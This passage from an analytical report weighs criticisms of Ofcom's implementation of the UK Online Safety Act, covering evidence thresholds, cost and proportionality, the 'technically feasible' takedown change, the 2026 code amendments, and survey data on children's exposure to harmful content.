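Some critics of the Act think precise rules are necessary. The internet lawyer Graham Smith (2026), in *Can the Online Safety Act be fixed?*, based this view on foreseeability, a principle of the rule of law and of the European Convention on Human Rights. Under this principle, people should be able to predict with reasonable certainty what a law requires of them. Smith argued that the Act therefore has to provide clear and precise rules, either in its own text or through Ofcom. England's Children's Commissioner, Rachel de Souza, had complained that the children's code read like a technical document written for companies. Smith replied that a code is meant to tell companies how to comply.

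Smith also warned against designing the law as if it applied only to large social networks. The government had estimated that 25,000 UK providers would be in scope and that 80 per cent of them had fewer than ten employees. Since the Network's catch-all was meant for all services, it would also have applied to forums run by volunteers, who are unlikely to have a lawyer to tell them whether they have done enough.

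Users also need to know what to expect, because a platform can affect their freedom of expression when it acts to meet its duties. A livestreaming company that is unsure what Ofcom wants might end live broadcasting altogether, which would remove the risk but also take the feature away from everyone who used it lawfully.

The Act already contains a broad duty, which weakens this argument. Any provider that departs from the codes has to decide for itself which measures are proportionate. Health and safety law has also imposed general duties on employers since 1974. Smith's point about speech is harder to answer with that comparison, because a guard on a factory machine doesn't stop anyone from speaking. Smith's point is a strong reason to be precise about when a company should cut off a broadcast, but a much weaker reason to leave out a requirement to test a feature before launch.

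### Principles, lists and the later proposals

In November 2026, Jeremy Wright, the Secretary of State responsible when the government published its 2019 White Paper, told the Lords Communications and Digital Committee that ministers originally had to choose between a list of dos and don'ts for platforms and principles based on a duty of care. He said Woods and Perrin persuaded him to choose principles. A list, he said, "becomes out of date almost as soon as you have finished writing it".

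Wright believed that the Act would hold up over time and that it allowed more action than Ofcom was prepared to take. The committee had asked about an Ofcom report that found no significant change in children's exposure to harmful content nine months after the child safety duties took effect. Wright suggested that harms might be multiplying while regulators tried to keep pace. That could be true, but he offered no figures to support it, and he acknowledged that he might not be impartial about the Act.

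His evidence is a good guide to what ministers wanted in 2019, but it is less helpful for interpreting the law Parliament passed four years later, which combines broad duties with a safe harbour and a requirement for detailed codes. Parliament kept Wright's principles in the duties but left Ofcom to write codes that are much closer to a list of measures. Ofcom has been extending that list since, and the minister Ian Murray announced the latest additions in November in *Updates to Ofcom's Online Safety Codes of Practice* (2026).

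In January 2026 the Network published *Strengthening the Online Safety Act*, a ten-point plan addressed to ministers. In a presentation that March, Walsh (2026) described the plan as a response to Ofcom's "narrow, cautious approach" to risk assessment and the codes, the neglect of safety by design, and the pressure on regulators to encourage growth. Asked about the plan in Parliament, the minister Kanishka Narayan called the Network's contributions an important part of the government's dialogue with civil society, but he did not commit to any of the ten points.

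A more concrete proposal followed in May 2026, when 44 organisations backed a Safety by Design Code of Practice. *Platforms face civil society calls for binding UK safety by design framework* (2026), from the regulatory news service MLex, reported that the code would require platforms to check that a product is safe before releasing it, make children's accounts private by default and limit features designed to be addictive. The organisations wanted ministers to add the code to Ofcom's framework and define "safety by design" in the Act. That request fits Woods's later remark that she had expected Ofcom to go further without explicit instructions from Parliament.

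The Network published a poll in support, which found that 84 per cent of UK adults believed that regulating platforms to make them safe before public use would keep everyone safe online. The End Violence Against Women Coalition's *UK public want social media platforms to be safe by design* (2026) also reported the poll. The result is evidence that people like the aim, but much weaker evidence of whether they would accept the drawbacks or which rules they would choose.

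The new code also brings the critics closer to Ofcom's approach. 5Rights Foundation's *Safety by Design Code of Practice* was meant to clarify which specific measures platforms must adopt. A private default setting is a fixed measure that Ofcom can easily check. Testing before launch comes from the 2024 catch-all, and its effect still depends on what the company does with the results. The livestreaming company could make every teenager's account private and still have to decide what to do about the viewers a teenager has accepted as followers.

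In mid-2026 the Network and 47 partners urged the new Prime Minister to adopt both the code and the ten-point plan. Their joint statement, which the campaign group Check My Ads signed and published, also called for a new digital Bill every year and a standing committee of both Houses to monitor it, so that the law could keep up with new harms.

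## Evidence, cost and revision in stages

Before putting a measure in a code, Ofcom must decide whether it works, what it would cost and which services it should apply to. The Network argued that these decisions favoured the industry in the first codes, and that delaying further measures, which Ofcom promised would fill the gaps, left people at risk in the meantime.

In December 2024, Ofcom described how it decides whether to recommend a measure to every provider or only to some. It considers how common and serious the harm is, how well the measure combats it, the direct and indirect costs, the effect on privacy and freedom of expression, and any risks the measure creates. It weighs these factors against each other and sets no minimum threshold for any of them.

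Ofcom pointed out that evidence of a risk doesn't always show how to reduce that risk proportionately. For example, people might post intimate images of former partners without consent on a website with 50,000 UK users. A charity might suggest that uploaders should have to confirm the other person's consent before an image appears. There is plenty of evidence that such images do harm, but Ofcom would also want to know whether asking for confirmation deters anyone, what it costs and how many lawful images it would block.

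### The evidence threshold

The Act does not specify how much evidence Ofcom needs before it recommends a measure. Schedule 4 requires measures to be proportionate and technically feasible, and directs Ofcom to consider the accuracy, effectiveness and bias of "proactive technology", such as software that scans for illegal content. In its February 2024 response, the Online Safety Act Network noted that Ofcom had explained how it judged research on harms, by looking at method, ethics and independence, but not how it judged evidence for measures. Ofcom had left out some measures it thought "may be effective", mainly because it had limited evidence about the technology.

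The Network's main objection was that the companies hold much of the missing evidence. A company that tests its own features knows more about them than Ofcom does, and has little reason to publish results that could lead to new obligations. If a regulator waits for published evidence, a company can delay regulation by withholding its findings. The Network cited allegations made by New Mexico's attorney general in court filings against Meta. According to the filings, a 2021 Meta presentation estimated that 100,000 children a day received sexual harassment online. The attorney general also alleges that a safety review for Reels, Meta's short-video product, concluded that the company should either detect more harmful content or stop recommending videos of children.

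The Network also feared that the codes would require no more than current industry practice. It is easiest to show that a measure works when some companies already use it, and Ofcom said in its draft that the first codes aimed to "capture existing good practice within industry". Such codes can make the worst companies catch up, but they require little of the better ones.

An Ofcom official gave the Network its best evidence for this complaint. At a webinar for businesses on 31 January 2024, the official said that "for quite a while" some voluntary principles would go further than the codes, until Ofcom could catch up. Ofcom can't enforce a voluntary principle, but the official explained that recommending one was easier than meeting the standard of evidence for a code. One person's remarks are not a statement of policy, but these fit Ofcom's published approach, and the official had no obvious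 reason to exaggerate the weakness of the codes.

The remark was also hard to reconcile with what Ofcom had told Parliament. In April 2023 its chief executive, Melanie Dawes, wrote to peers that Ofcom was "well-advanced in gathering the necessary evidence", including evidence on the systems that services could use.

Other groups made similar complaints. The Molly Rose Foundation, a suicide prevention charity, accused Ofcom of using a standard of proof closer to the criminal courts' "beyond reasonable doubt", and the 5Rights Foundation criticised its "fixation" on evidence from providers. The Network wanted Ofcom to apply the precautionary principle, as Woods and Perrin had proposed in 2019, and to use its catch-all measure as a stopgap while better evidence came in.

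Ofcom denied that its threshold for evidence was too high. It said it had applied the threshold required by the Act and by the general principles of public law, under which a court can overturn a regulator's decision if it has no rational basis. It had written the draft before January 2024, when it gained the power to demand information from companies. Some of its measures rested on limited or indirect evidence, supported by logic. It thought good evidence mattered most for measures that could seriously affect people's rights, such as surveillance or banning users.

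This answers the Molly Rose Foundation well, because nobody could prove a case beyond reasonable doubt with indirect evidence and logic. It answers the Network less well, since Ofcom still did not explain why logic was enough for some measures and not for others. Testing a feature before launch, for example, needn't involve surveillance or bans, so Ofcom's best reason for demanding strong evidence hardly applies to it. However, while the precautionary principle can justify acting on the hypothetical website, it doesn't establish whether the consent question would work.

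### Cost and the size of the service

The Online Safety Act Network accused Ofcom of treating proportionality as mainly a matter of saving companies money. Cost is not among the factors listed in section 10 of the Act. The Network also counted 20 uses of the word "onerous" in the volume on the draft codes, and objected that a regulator responsible for reducing harm should not describe safety measures that way.

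A word count is weak evidence, and another of the Network's examples supports its case less than it appears to. Ofcom had estimated that most services could write an internal content policy in a few weeks, for thousands of pounds. It still decided not to recommend one to smaller, low-risk services, "even though the costs of this measure are low", because it assumed they would have little content to assess and so would benefit little. The Network replied that Ofcom had no evidence for this assumption. That is a fair criticism, but of how Ofcom estimated benefits.

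The Network had a stronger case when it complained that Ofcom had examined costs to companies without similarly examining costs to victims, the police and support services. Ofcom later acknowledged that it had generally not put a monetary value on harms such as psychological damage, because it lacked robust data, but said it had still given them "significant weight". That may be true, but outsiders can't easily check how much weight an unquantified harm received against a cost in pounds.

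Ofcom gave legal and practical reasons for considering cost. The Act makes a provider's size and capacity relevant, and section 7 of the Communications Act 2003 requires Ofcom to assess the likely impact of its proposals on small and micro businesses. That duty doesn't require Ofcom to exempt these businesses, and Ofcom did not claim that it did. Ofcom also argued that high costs can hurt users if a company cuts other investment or leaves the UK. But it said a measure could be proportionate even if it forced some services to close, since users may be better off without a service that causes significant harm if its provider won't pay to prevent it.

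The draft codes reserved many measures for services that were large (more than seven million monthly UK users) or "multi-risk" (at medium or high risk of at least two kinds of illegal harm). The website with 50,000 users is not large, and if intimate image abuse is its only serious risk, it isn't multi-risk either, so it could enter the safe harbour with a shorter list of measures. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a think tank that studies extremism, warned Ofcom that a provider with a second risk would have a reason to play it down.

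Ofcom reasoned that measures designed for every kind of harm do less good on a service with only one kind, and that a measure on a large service protects more people. This reasoning works for a general forum with an occasional fraud problem, but badly for a site that exists mainly to cause one kind of harm. Respondents to the consultation gave suicide forums and sites that collect "revenge porn" as examples. Lord Parkinson had told peers that a small platform that was "a font of illegal content" could not use its size as an excuse.

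Ofcom did apply some of its most demanding measures, including those on grooming and on detecting child sexual abuse material, to high-risk services even if they were small. The Network's complaint is therefore stronger for some harms, such as intimate image abuse, than for others.

In the final codes, Ofcom also exempted smaller, low-risk services from some measures. Ofcom had earlier advised ministers to leave small, high-risk platforms out of category 1, the group of services with the most duties, arguing that the illegal harms duties would cover them. In *Online Safety Act*, a post published the same day as the codes, the Network feared that those duties were now getting weaker too. But the exemptions were for low-risk services, so they should not have helped the high-risk platforms that worried the Network most, provided those platforms assessed their risks honestly.

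### Takedown where technically feasible

The Online Safety Act Network was especially angry about a late change to the measure on taking down illegal content. The draft had recommended that services do this swiftly, but the final code required it only if it was "technically feasible". In its early 2025 statement, the Network wrote that Ofcom had made the change after feedback from "a small number" of industry stakeholders. Victims' groups learned of it only when Ofcom published the final documents, and Ofcom planned no further consultation on it.

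Schedule 4 partly supports Ofcom, because it requires measures to be technically feasible for the kinds of provider they apply to. A service with end-to-end encryption, for example, may be unable to delete an image from someone else's phone. But Schedule 4 requires Ofcom to consider feasibility when it chooses a measure. The new wording goes further by putting an exception inside the measure, which each provider will at first interpret for itself. A company could benefit from building a service that cannot remove illegal content. Ofcom could have reduced this risk by naming the kinds of service that qualified for the exception.

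The signatories also claimed that, with a few very limited exceptions, civil society's suggestions had not strengthened the codes, while industry's comments had led to many changes that weakened them. This is somewhat unfair to Ofcom, which had strengthened its governance measures in response to their complaint about unaddressed risks and had promised to consult on several of their other suggestions. The criticism of how Ofcom handled the takedown change is much harder to dismiss, because the people whom such a central measure was meant to protect should have had the chance to comment on the change.

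### Filling the gaps in stages

Ofcom replied to many of these complaints that the first codes were only a start. It explained that the safety duties would not take effect until codes were in force, so waiting for a fuller set would have delayed every protection, including the measures against grooming. Parliament had also set an 18-month deadline. Ofcom acknowledged that it was difficult to act quickly and also produce "the most far reaching set of Codes".

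This is a convincing reason for publishing an incomplete code in 2024, but whether phasing was a good answer to the gaps depends on how quickly Ofcom filled them. In December 2024 it promised to consult the following spring on several missing measures. The consultation that led to Ofcom's *Statement* (2025) on additional safety measures opened on 30 June 2025 and also covered livestreaming and the spread of illegal content through recommender systems. Ofcom submitted its amendments on 16 November 2026.

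The table compares the main gaps with the summary of the amendments that Murray gave Parliament.

| Gap in the December 2024 codes | Amendments of November 2026 |
|---|---|
| Banning users who share child sexual abuse material | Included |
| Hash matching for terrorist material | Included |
| Detecting illegal material that nobody has identified before | Included for images of child sexual abuse; Ofcom will consult on other harms in spring 2027 |
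| Limiting the spread of illegal content through recommender systems | Included for children's feeds |
| Hash matching for intimate images shared without consent | Not mentioned |
| Plans for emergencies such as the riots of August 2024 | Not mentioned |
| Protections for children who livestream | Not mentioned |

*Updates to the Illegal Content and Protection of Children Codes of Practice* (2026), from the government's culture department (DCMS), lists a new code on proactive technologies and changes to four other codes. The changes to the illegal content codes for user-to-user services are labelled "No. 3", which suggests that Ofcom had drafted earlier sets, so a measure missing from this package may have appeared in one of them.

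The amendments came 23 months after the first illegal harms codes and more than 16 months after the consultation opened. Parliament then has to consider them, so the new measures can't apply before early 2027. In early 2025 the Network called a further wait of 18 months "unacceptable", and the actual wait will be longer.

Phasing did produce results. In 2023 Ofcom had too little evidence to recommend some detection technologies, but three years later it was recommending software to find new images of child sexual abuse. The Network had predicted that the first codes would remain the baseline for years, and Ofcom has at least raised it. But most of the additions in Murray's summary help services to find illegal content, remove it or punish the people who post it. The main exceptions are the change to children's feeds and the use of age checks to decide which accounts need protection from strangers.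 Ofcom has been quicker to fill gaps in its list than to move towards the safety testing and redesign that Woods and Walsh wanted.

In October 2026, Sir Ian Cheshire, who had become Ofcom's chair earlier that year, defended the regulator's pace to MPs (Digital, Culture, Media and Sport Committee, *Oral evidence*, 2026). He said that online safety had added 450 people to the organisation and that staff had spent a year and a half writing codes. Ofcom could not measure a company's response or enforce against it until a code existed, so this period could look like inactivity.

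Cheshire also said that Meta had sued Ofcom three times, and that Ofcom's head of legal was one of two lawyers in court that week against 50 from Meta, TikTok and X. He said Ofcom would not take "stupid risk profiles" on important cases, but would ask the government for more powers if it reached the limits of the Act. He acknowledged that people saw Ofcom as slow or legalistic, and thought the answer was partly better communication and partly better performance. He wanted more money for online safety, particularly to enforce the planned social media ban for under-16s.

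The lawsuits are a good reason for Ofcom to collect solid evidence before it acts, since it could lose a measure altogether in court. The workload is a weaker excuse for delay. If each new risk needs its own measure, with its own evidence, impact assessment and consultation, some of the delay comes from the kind of code Ofcom chose to write.

### Children's exposure to harmful content

Two days after Cheshire spoke, Ofcom published its first *Report on content harmful to children* (2026), which section 63 of the Act requires at least every three years. Ofcom found no significant change in the share of children who came across harmful content during the first nine months of the child safety duties, according to EconoTimes' *Ofcom Finds No Significant Change in UK Children's Exposure to Harmful Content* (2026). Ofcom also found no new evidence that the effects on children had become more or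 less severe.

In May, Ofcom had already published figures that supported the same conclusion in its *Children's online experiences research report* (2026). They come from its Children's Online Safety Tracker, a survey that asks children aged 8 to 17 what they remember seeing. Ofcom ran the first wave in March and April 2025, before the duties took effect that July, and the second wave afterwards. Lisbon Council's *Outcomes of reporting harmful content among 11-17 year olds*, which analyses the survey, gives the sample as 6,529 children.

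After the duties took effect, 73 per cent of 11- to 17-year-olds had encountered harmful content within four weeks, according to CARE's *Ofcom increases scrutiny on YouTube and TikTok over child safety* (2026). Of these children, 35 per cent came across it while scrolling through their feeds.

Ofcom published these results less than ten months after the duties took effect, so the survey may have come too early to detect much change. In April and May 2026, the Molly Rose Foundation (2026) surveyed teenagers and found that over a third were still seeing high-risk content about suicide, self-harm, depression or eating disorders, a similar result to its survey a year earlier. The foundation campaigns for stronger regulation and signed both of the Network's statements on the illegal harms codes that listed signatories, but its result agrees with Ofcom's.

 

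These findings are disappointing for Ofcom, but they can't show that a systemic approach would have done better. The duties applied to every service in scope from the same day, and no comparable group of services followed the Network's catch-all measure instead. We also don't know how exposure would have changed without the codes. The main figure counts how many children saw something harmful, not how often, so a child who went from seeing forty posts about self-harm a month to seeing one still counts as exposed.

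The children's codes also already contained an important design measure, under which riskier services should filter harmful content out of children's feeds. If feeds are still a common route to harm, the companies may not have made the change properly, or the change may not work very well. Ofcom suspected that the companies were at fault. In May it complained that neither TikTok nor YouTube had committed to significant changes to their feeds, which both companies insisted were already safe. A company that resists a specific measure might also resist a general duty to reduce risk, in which case tougher enforcement would help more than a different code.

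Another result from the tracker is closer to what the Network had predicted. Among children aged 11 to 17 who reported harmful content, the share who were told that the platform would look into it rose from 13 to 27 per cent between the two waves, while the share who said the platform had taken the content down fell from 41 to 27 per cent. The Lisbon Council called this a shift towards "process over outcome". Children may have started reporting milder content that platforms had no duty to remove, so the fall doesn't prove that moderation got worse. But a company could cite its quicker replies as evidence that its complaints system had improved, even though a smaller share of the children who complained said the content was removed.
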